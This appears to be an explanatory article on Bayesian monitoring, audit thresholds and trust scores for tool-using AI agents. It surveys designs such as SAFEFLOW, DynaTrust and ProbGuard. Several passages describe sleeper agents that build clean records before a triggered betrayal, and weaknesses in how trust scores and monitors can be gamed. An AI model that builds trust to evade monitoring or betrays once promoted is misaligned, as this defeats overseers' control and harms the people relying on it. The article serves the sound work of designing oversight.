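# Bayesian risk models for real-time audit and assurance of AI agent actions

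## How a probability of harm triggers an audit

A Bayesian risk model for AI agents estimates the probability that an agent's action is harmful, starting from how often harm occurs and revising that figure as evidence arrives. It calls for a closer check when the probability is high enough, given the stakes, that the harm the check is expected to prevent outweighs the resources it takes. This basic reasoning is older than AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as send payments, edit databases and run code. No single established system is called a "Bayesian risk model", but several designs have been published, some Bayesian throughout and some built on related statistics.

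The item under suspicion is usually an action, meaning one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as a payment or a change to a file. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, uses the term "consequential actions" for tool calls that change an application's state or have external effects. The stakes of these actions vary widely. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which surveys 177,000 tools available to agents, treats a tool for submitting feedback as less consequential than one for trading cryptocurrency.

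The volume of actions and the limits of human attention make it hard for a person to check everything an agent does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can operate at superhuman speed and scale, and that oversight can cost so much that it undermines the reason for deploying them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions between people and agents, found that the company's coding agent was working on its own for longer stretches. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a person who approves every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

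Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, quantified that worry with a simulation built on 125 coding actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only the riskiest-looking 64% of actions were sent. No human reviewers took part, and the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The simulation therefore shows that more review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but not how fast they tire.

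Operators therefore split the work between monitors and audits. A monitor is an automated system that scores every action, or every run (the sequence of actions an agent takes on one task). It has to be cheap and quick, and it makes mistakes. An audit is a slower, more expensive check of an action, a run or a sample of either, by a person or a stronger tool. Assurance is a justified statement that an agent's rate of harm is below a stated level, made for someone who relies on it, such as a customer, an insurer or a regulator. A year of monitoring isn't enough by itself to justify that statement, and an audit that clears one payment is little evidence about the next thousand.

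### Bayes' rule in odds form

A monitor's flag is evidence about whether an action is harmful, and Bayes' rule determines how much that evidence should change the probability of harm. The probability before the evidence is called the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. An operator who knows nothing specific about the action can use the base rate as the prior. The base rate is the share of all actions, flagged or not, that are harmful.

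The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. For a yes-or-no test, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result as the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. For a monitor, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful actions it flags, which is one minus its miss rate. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless actions it flags.

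In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions, which is 9, and 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,009 flagged actions, 9 are harmful, so a flagged action has about a 0.9% probability of being harmful. The odds form gives the same answer, because prior odds of 1 to 9,999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90 give posterior odds of about 1 to 111.

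Most people expect a much higher number from a monitor with those error rates because they neglect how rare the condition was to begin with, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. The same arithmetic applies wherever harm is rare.

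It also tells a designer where to put the effort. In the invented example, a monitor improved to catch all 10 harmful actions would raise the probability behind a flag only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. (The better catch rate still matters for another reason: it saves the tenth action from slipping past.)

Evidence can also accumulate, since the posterior after one observation is the prior for the next. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it flags the action too, the odds rise by another factor of 90 and the probability of harm reaches about 45%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.99, or roughly a tenth, and the probability falls to about 0.09%. These figures depend on the monitors being independent. Two monitors built on the same language model may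 well wrongly flag the same harmless oddities, and an operator who multiplies their ratios anyway will count one piece of evidence twice.

### When an audit is worth its cost

So a flag means a 0.9% probability of harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when most signals are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. Deciding whether a flag justifies an audit requires comparing the cost of acting on it with the cost of ignoring it.

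Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the cost of an audit, and d the share of the loss that an audit averts. An operator who skips the audit faces an expected loss of pL. An operator who audits pays c for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the audit cannot avert, p(1 − d)L. Auditing is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL. Cancelling the common terms leaves c < pdL, and so the rule is to audit when

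p > c / (dL)

Suppose an audit costs $50, a harmful action loses $20,000, and an audit averts 80% of that loss, or $16,000. An audit is then worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 50/16,000, or 0.31%. A flagged action has a 0.9% probability of harm, so the operator should audit it. Only one of about 99,000 unflagged actions is harmful, a probability of 0.001%, so the operator should not audit those.

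Over the 100,000 actions, that policy costs about $50,000 in audits and leaves $56,000 in expected losses, $20,000 of it from the one harmful action that the monitor misses. Auditing nothing would leave losses of $200,000. Auditing everything would cost $5 million and still leave $40,000. The monitor makes auditing worthwhile because it raises the estimated probability of harm above the threshold for a small group of actions. Without it, every action would have the base-rate probability of harm, 0.01%, which is below the threshold, and the operator would do best to audit none of them.

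The line moves with the stakes:

| Loss if harmful (L) | Share averted (d) | Threshold | Flagged action (0.9%) | Unflagged action (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.8 | 3.1% | let through | let through |
| $20,000 | 0.8 | 0.31% | audit | let through |
| $20,000 | 0.1 | 2.5% | let through | let through |
| $10 million | 0.8 | 0.0006% | audit | audit |

With this monitor and this audit, a flagged action is worth auditing once the possible loss reaches about $7,000, and above about $6.2 million even an unflagged action is worth a $50 audit. Turan found a similar result to the latter for a guard built on a language model, tested on a set of actions chosen to be hard. When a missed dangerous action counted up to 50 times as much as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total loss was to escalate almost everything to a person. That calculation assumed the person was reliable, but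 if the reviewer tires, d falls as audits accumulate. The rule also minimises average cost, which is the wrong target for an operator that could not survive a single large loss. Such an operator should set L well above the accounting value of the loss.

The third row of the table shows an audit that comes too late. Once a bank transfer has cleared or an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, an auditor can document the damage and perhaps stop the agent from repeating it, but can recover little. This makes d small, which raises the threshold until the audit is no longer worthwhile, however bad the loss. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls asking a person after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". To get a high d for irreversible actions, an operator has to hold them until the audit is done and include the delay in c.

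*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds nearly the same rule into a software layer between an agent and its tools. The layer estimates the probability that a call is faulty and multiplies it by the consequence of a fault to get the expected harm. A check that leaves a fraction γ of the errors in place is worth running when (1 − γ) × probability × consequence exceeds its cost, so 1 − γ corresponds to d. The layer also chooses among kinds of check according to whether the operator can undo the action. A trial run in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) suits reversible changes, and human approval suits those that are irreversible or costly to compensate for.

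Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL only in simulation, on runs of 20 actions. With compute held equal, 14.75% of runs had a harmful side effect under a gate that ranked actions by probability of error alone, compared with 7.02% under CASEL. When they limited CASEL to one kind of check, automated verification, its figure rose to 15.53%, so most of the gain came from matching the check to the action. Ranking actions by probability times consequence did slightly better than CASEL, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. The simulation uses assumed values for how well each check works (human approval, for instance, removes 96% of errors), and real values of d could change the order of these results.

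The rule works well only if p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study the case where d = 1, in which an agent hands a decision to a person when its probability of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. They prove that a systematic bias in the probability raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. They then inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy from the models' behaviour on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model was overconfident. Averages can hide poor calibration, which is a mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80% against a true 78%, yet on single conditions it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. These were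 prediction tasks, not live tool calls, but the results are reason enough not to let an agent decide for itself when it needs an audit.

A wrong base rate causes the same problem. If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, a flagged action in the invented example has only a 0.09% probability of being harmful, and the $50 audits cost more than they save on average. Auditing flagged actions is worth the cost only if the base rate is above about 1 in 29,000. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 29,000 requires auditing a great many actions, and Axelsson conceded that the probabilities in his own calculation were subjective and that somebody would have to measure them.

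The threshold rule also simplifies by treating each action by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula in which the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of other actions that nobody reviewed, because errors feed into later steps. Without that feedback, the best policy under the formula is to review every action if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. With the feedback, some review can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is below the cost of checking it. The formula does not include a monitor and treats all actions as equally suspect, so it complements the threshold rule but does not replace it.

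### Actions, runs and agents

Because errors can feed into later steps, there is a question of which event the probability should refer to, and the published designs score three different things.

Some risk models score single actions. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, and the Actuarial Action Interface charges each action to a loss budget. A score on an action can arrive before the action takes effect, while d is still high, but it can miss harm that no single step reveals. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and email the file to an outside address. Each step may look ordinary on its own, even if together they leak customer data.

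A score for a whole run can take the sequence of actions into account. ProbGuard forecasts where a run is heading, and E-valuator checks after every step whether to raise an alarm. Belief at Risk uses a filter, a method that revises an estimate of a hidden state with each new observation, with a language model as the sensor. Moving from single actions to runs changes both the base rates and the error rates. With 50 actions per run, about 0.5% of runs contain a harmful action, 50 times the rate for single actions. But if the invented monitor's errors are independent from step to step, about 39% of entirely harmless runs will have at least one flag, because the monitor has 50 chances to raise a false alarm. An operator who audits every flagged run will therefore audit about two runs in five.

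Trust scores computed from past actions rate the agent. The hypothesis concerns the agent's tendency to cause harm, for instance that it does so more than once in 10,000 actions, and the evidence comes from many runs. Such a score can supply the prior for the agent's next action or justify narrowing its permissions, but it is of little help in judging whether a particular payment awaiting approval is harmful. The score also becomes outdated when the agent, its tasks or the monitor changes over time in a way that makes earlier data a poor guide. This is called drift, and a new version of the underlying model is enough to cause it.

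## Trust scores computed from an agent's past actions

An operator who has watched an agent for some time can replace the general base rate with the agent's own record. A common method is to count the agent's acceptable and unacceptable past actions and turn the two counts into a probability. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses such a count to decide when part of an agent system may handle more sensitive information.

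SAFEFLOW is a software layer that controls what passes between a user, a language-model agent and its tools. Each of these entities has a numbered trust level, with 0 the most trusted, and each piece of information starts with the level of its source. An entity cannot see information with a lower number than its own. It may read information with a higher number but not act on it. A verifier, a separate and more trusted language model, controls all changes of level. When it detects a violation, it immediately demotes the entity far enough that the entity can no longer see the kind of information it mishandled. Promotion is slower and depends on a trust score.

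### Counting with a Beta distribution

Suppose an entity has a fixed but unknown probability θ of completing an operation without a violation. A Beta distribution describes what an observer believes about θ by means of two positive numbers, α and β. Its density at θ is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

With α = β = 1 the density is flat, so every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the probability of the latest observation, which is θ for a success and 1 − θ for a violation. Multiplying by θ only raises the first exponent by one. The whole update therefore consists of adding 1 to α after a success or 1 to β after a violation. The mean, α/(α + β), is also the probability that the next operation will be a success. From a flat start, s successes and v violations give a mean of

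(s + 1) / (s + v + 2)

SAFEFLOW starts from the flat prior and counts the entity's latest 100 operations across all its tasks. If the mean exceeds a threshold (Li and colleagues suggest 0.98), the verifier promotes the entity by one level. A promotion of two or more levels requires a longer window, such as 150, 200 or more operations.

If every operation counts as 1, 48 clean operations give a mean of exactly 0.98, and the 49th raises it to 50/51, just above the threshold. A full window with one violation still passes, with a mean of 100/102, but one with two violations fails, with a mean of 99/102, or 0.971. A full window with no violations has a mean of 101/102, or 0.990, which is the highest possible score.

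After 49 clean operations, the flat prior still leaves a 36% probability (0.98 to the power of 50) that the entity's true success rate is below 0.98. An entity with 99 successes and one violation has exactly the same posterior mean, based on about twice as many operations. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of reputation, uses separate variables for a reputation's level and its maturity (the amount of evidence behind it), whereas SAFEFLOW's threshold depends only on the level.

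The threshold also works poorly with the demotion rule. An entity that commits a violation after 99 clean operations loses its level immediately, but its score stays above 0.98. The published rule neither clears the counts nor imposes a waiting period, so the score does not prevent the entity from being promoted again.

In the full version of the rule, each operation has a weight of c × e^(−k × level), where level is the level of the information involved, so operations on sensitive information move the score more. Li and colleagues give no values for c and k, although the result depends heavily on them. A clean record scores above 0.98 once its weights add up to more than 48. Five operations are enough if each weighs 10, but if each weighs 0.1, the 100 operations in the window add up to only 10, and the verifier can never promote the entity by this route.

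The reported tests switch the whole SAFEFLOW framework on or off, so they provide little evidence about the trust score itself. In 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and system screens, ten models took unsafe actions in 56% to 79% of cases without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. The framework also refused all 440 variants of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a public benchmark. The information-flow rules and the verifier's checks could account for all of these results. The score also depends on the verifier, because any violation the verifier misses counts as a success.

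### Forgetting old evidence

A forgetting factor reduces an operation's weight gradually, whereas a window of 100 keeps it at full weight until it drops out. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a forgetting factor in a controller that grants and revokes an agent's permissions. The controller keeps a count a of successes and a count b of failures. After each check of the agent's conduct, it multiplies both counts by a factor γ just below 1, then adds 1 to a if the agent passed or a penalty ω to b if it failed. Trust is a/(a + b). With γ = 0.99, an observation loses half its weight after 69 more checks.

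The penalty makes trust fall faster than it rises, and it also changes where trust settles. Suppose the agent passes each check with a constant probability ρ. The expected counts stop changing when each step adds as much as the discount removes:

a = γa + ρ, so a = ρ/(1 − γ)

b = γb + ω(1 − ρ), so b = ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ)

The factor 1 − γ cancels when one count is divided by the sum of both, which leaves

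trust = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With a penalty of 3, the trust score therefore settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 for an agent that passes 90% of its checks, and at about 0.13 for one that passes 30%. In a simulation by Nipu and colleagues, the steady scores differed from the formula's values by 0.007 on average.

This score is deliberately lower than the agent's reliability, which is reasonable for deciding on permissions, but it can't be used as a probability. An operator who read a trust of 0.75 as a 25% chance of failure would overstate the true 10% chance by a factor of 2.5. The penalty divides the odds of success by ω, so multiplying the score's odds by ω recovers the real odds. Here ω is 3, and the penalty turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1.

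Forgetting has another effect that is harder to defend, because the discount applies to the prior as well as to the evidence. Suppose both counts start at 1 and the agent never fails. After n actions b has shrunk to γ^n, while a approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a factor of 0.99. Trust therefore climbs towards 1, even though the counts never hold more than about 100 actions' worth of evidence. The table gives the probability of a violation on the next action under three ways of counting, all from a flat prior:

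| Clean actions in a row | No forgetting | Window of 100 | Forgetting factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 175 |
| 500 | 1 in 502 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 2.3 million |

Errors of this size would change audit decisions. With the $50 audit from the earlier example, an action that could lose $10 million is worth auditing if its probability of harm is above 1 in 160,000. If violations are harmful actions, an operator who relied on the forgetting factor would let such an action through after 1,000 clean ones, while an operator who used either of the other two methods would audit it.

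A designer can avoid the problem by discounting only the evidence and adding the prior back each time the system computes a score. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) does this for language-model agents that negotiate with one another. Its scores stay between 1/12 and 11/12 because it uses a flat prior and the remembered evidence is worth at most 10 observations. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one observation per action, the upper limit would be 101/102, the same as SAFEFLOW's. The choice also matters for other designs. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a flat prior and discounts past counts, and *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) applies a forgetting factor, with 0.99 as its example, to an agent's beliefs about propositions.

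A forgetting factor also lets an agent regain trust quickly after a failure. With a factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 3, a single failure after a long clean run lowers trust from almost 1 to 0.97, and about 40 clean actions bring it back above 0.98.

### When the past is a poor guide

All of these scores assume that the next action resembles the ones already counted. Forgetting relaxes this assumption slightly by letting the probability of a violation drift slowly, but it helps little with a sudden change.

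A model update is one such change. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive versions of each of four open chat-model lines on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one version to the next, against roughly 2.2 points expected from sampling noise alone, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. These were small models answering questions, and four of the benchmarks were modified versions, so the figures may not carry over to agents that use tools. Still, they give operators good reason not to assume that an old version's record applies to the new one.

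Under SAFEFLOW's rule, a new version inherits its predecessor's record in the window. If the predecessor left 100 clean operations and the new version commits violations in 5% of its operations, the score doesn't fall below 0.98 until the second violation, which comes after 40 operations on average. The demotion rule would react sooner, at the first violation the verifier detects.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that a version change should cancel earlier evidence and force a new validation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) takes a similar approach to skills, the add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Its trust score halves after about 69 days without an update, and each update triggers a fresh evaluation. After a reset, an agent would need another 49 clean operations to pass SAFEFLOW's threshold, and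 one that changes every week might never reach it. A reset also requires somebody to know about the change, and Mittal points out that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged listing without telling anyone. Test tasks with known answers and expiry dates on old evidence would catch some of these replacements, but Mittal's proposal is conceptual and reports no experiments.

New tasks raise a similar problem because SAFEFLOW pools operations from all tasks. An entity with a clean record of looking up train times could gain access to confidential contracts. Mittal instead lets reliability vary with the input. An agent's listing might include a reliability of 0.91 on a named benchmark and a warning that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The equivalent in a Beta model is to keep a separate pair of counts for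 each type of task. The evidence behind each score is then more relevant, but there is less of it. A hundred clean operations spread evenly over ten types leave ten for each, which gives a score of 11/12, or 0.917, well below 0.98.

If an agent has never done a task, it has no counts for that task, and its score is the prior. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, had this problem with a prototype that estimates how far users should trust a chatbot. They set the initial trust at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, although the tasks concerned hiring, finance and law. After running 15 sessions, they listed this starting value among the prototype's departures from its own design requirements. CRiDiT combines evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave part of a belief uncommitted, but a Beta score would depend just as much on its starting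 value.

The hardest case is a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until some trigger, in this case access to a large action. On small actions, a sleeper and an honest agent produce the same clean record, so the likelihood ratio of that record is 1. If 1 agent in 1,000 is a sleeper, the probability that this one is a sleeper remains 1 in 1,000 after 100 or even 10,000 clean small actions. The Beta score rises anyway, because it measures the success rate on small actions, which carry no information about how the agent will behave on the large one.

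A good reputation can make betrayal more attractive. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better record brings an agent larger tasks, which increases what it could gain from a single betrayal. The agent weighs that gain against the future income it would lose and the cost of starting again. If a new identity is cheap and a new reputation quick to build, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest. The model is theoretical and assumes that the agent, or the person controlling it, maximises returns. That assumption fits an open market where strangers offer agents for hire better than it fits a company running its own agents.

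Designers have tried to make trust harder to earn and easier to lose. SAFEFLOW's weights reduce what an entity gains from handling unimportant information, if c is small enough. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines Beta counts with a heavy penalty for failures and extra weight for critical tasks, and does not discount old evidence. In tests on teams of coding agents, some of which turned malicious when triggered, it stopped 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A stricter policy that isolated an agent after any failed check stopped 94.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. Removing the trust update from DynaTrust lowered the share of attacks stopped by about 5 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and framework. This is direct evidence that the trust score helped stop attacks. SAFEFLOW's tests provide no such direct evidence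 for its own score.

Those attackers struck repeatedly, however. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's trust first dropped sharply at turn 7, but DynaTrust isolated it only at turn 69. An attacker who needs a single success would not have to avoid isolation for that long. DynaTrust then replaces the isolated agent with a copy that has a clean memory and trust score. This works if the fault was in the memory, but a trigger trained into the underlying model would remain in the copy.

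Nipu and colleagues address sleepers by keeping five scores for each agent, covering the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. A low reliability score lowers the scores that depend on it, so an agent cannot compensate for false claims by being cooperative. A permission lasts only while the combined score and the relevant separate scores stay above their thresholds. In the simulation, the reliability of an agent's claims suddenly dropped to 30% while its behaviour remained good. The controller revoked its permission after 3.1 steps on average.

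That speed depends on the settings. Under the simulation's forgetting factor of 0.985 and penalty of 3, three such steps lower the score for reliable claims only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The combined score must therefore have already been close to the revocation threshold of 0.55. The reported results do not include how often healthy agents lost their permissions. The simulated sleeper also fails most of its checks after it turns harmful, whereas one that passed every check until a single harmful action would still have its permission when it took that action.

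Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves, which does not require detecting the sleeper in advance. A larger deposit makes betrayal less profitable but also raises the cost of operating honestly. The deposit deters misconduct only if someone can establish the misconduct afterwards and the deposit is large relative to what the agent could take. Without such a deposit, an operator has little reason to let a record of small actions lower the prior probability of misconduct in a large one. It is safer to start from the base rate of misconduct for actions of that size, however good the agent's score.

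## ProbGuard's forecast of where a run is heading

A trust score does not change with what the agent is doing at the moment, even though a household robot with a clean record is more dangerous than usual when it is leaving the kitchen with the stove on. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates risk from the agent's current situation. The monitor uses traces, the records of earlier runs, to compute the probability that the present run will stay safe until it ends. If that probability is too low, the monitor intervenes before anything has gone wrong.

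### From conditions to a probability

ProbGuard reduces a situation to a few true-or-false conditions, which experts choose. For the rule that a robot must not leave a lit stove for longer than a set time, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so three conditions give at most eight states. The experts mark the unsafe states and rule out impossible moves between states, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

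The software then converts each trace into a sequence of states and counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

A small invented chain shows how step-by-step probabilities become a forecast. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of entering an unsafe state, an 18% chance of finishing its task and an 80% chance of staying where it is. Let r be the probability that the run ends unsafe. Either the agent becomes unsafe at the next step, or it stays put and faces the same prospects again:

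r = 0.02 + 0.80r, so r = 0.02/0.20 = 0.10

A 2% risk per step therefore means a 10% risk for the run and a 90% probability of staying safe. A chain with more states has one such equation for each state, and ProbGuard passes the equations to PRISM, a standard program for solving them. Because the chain is fixed, ProbGuard can compute all the answers in advance and look them up during the run, which takes 28 milliseconds per decision with 16 states.

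The operator sets a threshold θ, the minimum acceptable probability that the run stays safe, so a higher θ is stricter. At θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes when the forecast risk exceeds 10%. It can stop the run, ask a person, or re-prompt the agent. Re-prompting adds a warning to the agent's instructions that names the rule at risk, the current state and the dangerous transition.

Under the earlier audit rule, θ should equal 1 − c/(dL). A threshold of 0.9 is right for an intervention that costs a tenth of the loss it averts. For the $50 audit in the earlier example, the threshold would be 0.9969.

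### A prior inside the smoothing rule

Plain counting fails when a possible transition never occurs in the traces. It gives that transition a probability of zero, and if it was the only way to reach an unsafe state, the forecast risk is also zero. ProbGuard avoids this by adding one imaginary observation to every transition the experts allow. If the traces contain n(i,j) moves from state i to state j and n(i) moves out of state i in total, and state i has k allowed successors, the estimated probability is

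(n(i,j) + 1) / (n(i) + k)

Wang and colleagues present this as Laplace smoothing, a standard remedy for sparse data. It is also exactly what Bayes' rule gives with a flat prior. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to k, with a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

As with the Beta distribution, the density is flat when every α is 1, and each observed move to state j adds 1 to αⱼ. The mean probability of moving to state j is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the αs, which is the smoothing formula. With two successors, the formula becomes the trust score's (s + 1)/(s + v + 2).

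A flat prior is a strong assumption when one outcome is disastrous. Suppose the traces contain 10 visits to a state with 4 allowed successors, one of them unsafe, and the agent never made the unsafe move. The rule still gives that move a probability of (0 + 1)/(10 + 4) = 1/14, or 7%. The estimate is above zero only because of the prior, which gave each of the four successors a 25% probability.

The effect grows over a whole run. If the agent finished its task on 2 of those 10 visits, finishing has a probability of 3/14, three times that of the unsafe move. If the remaining moves lead back to the same state or to one that is equally risky, the forecast risk for the run is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. At θ = 0.9, the monitor would intervene even though no recorded run had gone wrong.

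The 7% would fall to 1% after 96 clean visits, and after 9,996 it would reach 1 in 10,000, the base rate in the first section's example. A designer could instead give the unsafe outcome a smaller α. With 0.01 for that outcome and 1 for each of the others, the same 10 visits would give a probability of 0.08%. The designer would then have to justify the 0.01, again without knowing the base rate.

ProbGuard also keeps only the mean of each distribution. Nine unsafe moves in 136 visits would give the same estimate, 1/14, as none in 10 visits, though the first rests on much more evidence. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) keeps a range for each transition and reports the highest risk that any chain within those ranges allows. If the small chain's unsafe probability were between 1% and 4% and its finishing probability between 16% and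 20%, the forecast could range from about 5% to 20%, and the monitor would report 20%. The method was developed for autonomous machines such as aircraft. It is cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

### The household and driving tests

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The tasks came from the public benchmark SafeAgentBench.

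| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the run below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting, which stops runs below 0.9, appears to do little better than stopping runs at random. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so every run seems to have either ended unsafe or completed its task. If so, this setting prevented about 94% of the unsafe runs and 82% of the successful ones, which gives a stop a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.82, or roughly 1.1. At 0.3 the ratio is about 1.6. The flat prior may have caused some of the unnecessary stops, but the reported tests do not isolate its effect.

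Re-prompting did much better, lowering unsafe outcomes by 27 percentage points and completion by only 12, probably because an agent that receives a mistaken warning can still finish its task. Re-prompting relies on the agent to heed the warning, so it suits a careless agent better than a malicious one.

The driving test used the Apollo simulator, whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. For this test, Wang and colleagues replaced smoothing with plain counting, so this version has no prior. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within 10 seconds of a yellow light. The monitor handles these by adding a countdown to the state, so the state includes the history that matters for the rule.

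ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven test scenarios, but how early it did so depended on the threshold θ. Its longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, came at θ = 0.7, but at that setting it also flagged every safe scenario, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 1 and carried no information. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 0% at θ = 0.3. At 0.3, ProbGuard still gave a useful 12.57 seconds' warning of the same collision. In other scenarios, its warnings at 0.3 came 0.34 seconds before a collision and 0.01 seconds before a car ran a red light, too late for most responses. The safe recordings came from only six scenarios, too few to establish that false alarms are rare.

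ProbGuard predicted the collision 12.57 seconds ahead. REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule, gave at most 1.71 seconds' warning of the same collision and at most 3.53 seconds in the red-light case. The comparison does not include REDriver's false-alarm rates, so a longer warning does not prove that ProbGuard is the better monitor.

### Thirty traces and a fixed model

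Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces, which they acknowledge is far fewer than their statistical guarantee requires. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the chain's forecast is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. For the driving models, guaranteeing this for the single property that the monitor checks would take between 185 and 1,016 traces. For the household models, a stronger guarantee that covers a whole class of properties would take between 530 and 100,000 traces.

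The numbers are so large because small errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the forecast. In the driving models, the car has a more than 99.9% chance of staying in the same state at each step, and some other transitions have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Suppose a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per step of crashing and a 3 in 100,000 chance of arriving. Its risk of crashing before it arrives is 25%. If the true chance of crashing were 2 in 100,000 per step, the risk would be 40%. It would take a great many recorded steps to tell these two crash rates apart.

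Even the full guarantee would be too loose for many audit decisions. An error of 10 percentage points is 32 times the 0.31% at which the $50 audit becomes worthwhile. The guarantee also assumes that the experts have chosen suitable states, and collecting more traces cannot fix a state that omits something important.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) provides some evidence on how many traces are needed and how to choose the states. The study recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet in simulated office and technical tasks. Its states depend on the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert these into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The chain predicted the next level correctly 66% of the time when trained on 35 traces and about 74% when trained on all 357,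 with most of the gain reached by about 200. A small set of traces can therefore capture the common transitions, but this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the chain predicts the rare ones that lead to harm.

The ProbGuard paper also tests the assumption that the current state is enough to predict the next one. A chain that also used the previous state predicted the next state with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the simpler chain, and a statistical test clearly rejected the simpler chain. Yet the monitors built on the two chains performed identically, detecting 94.7% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%.

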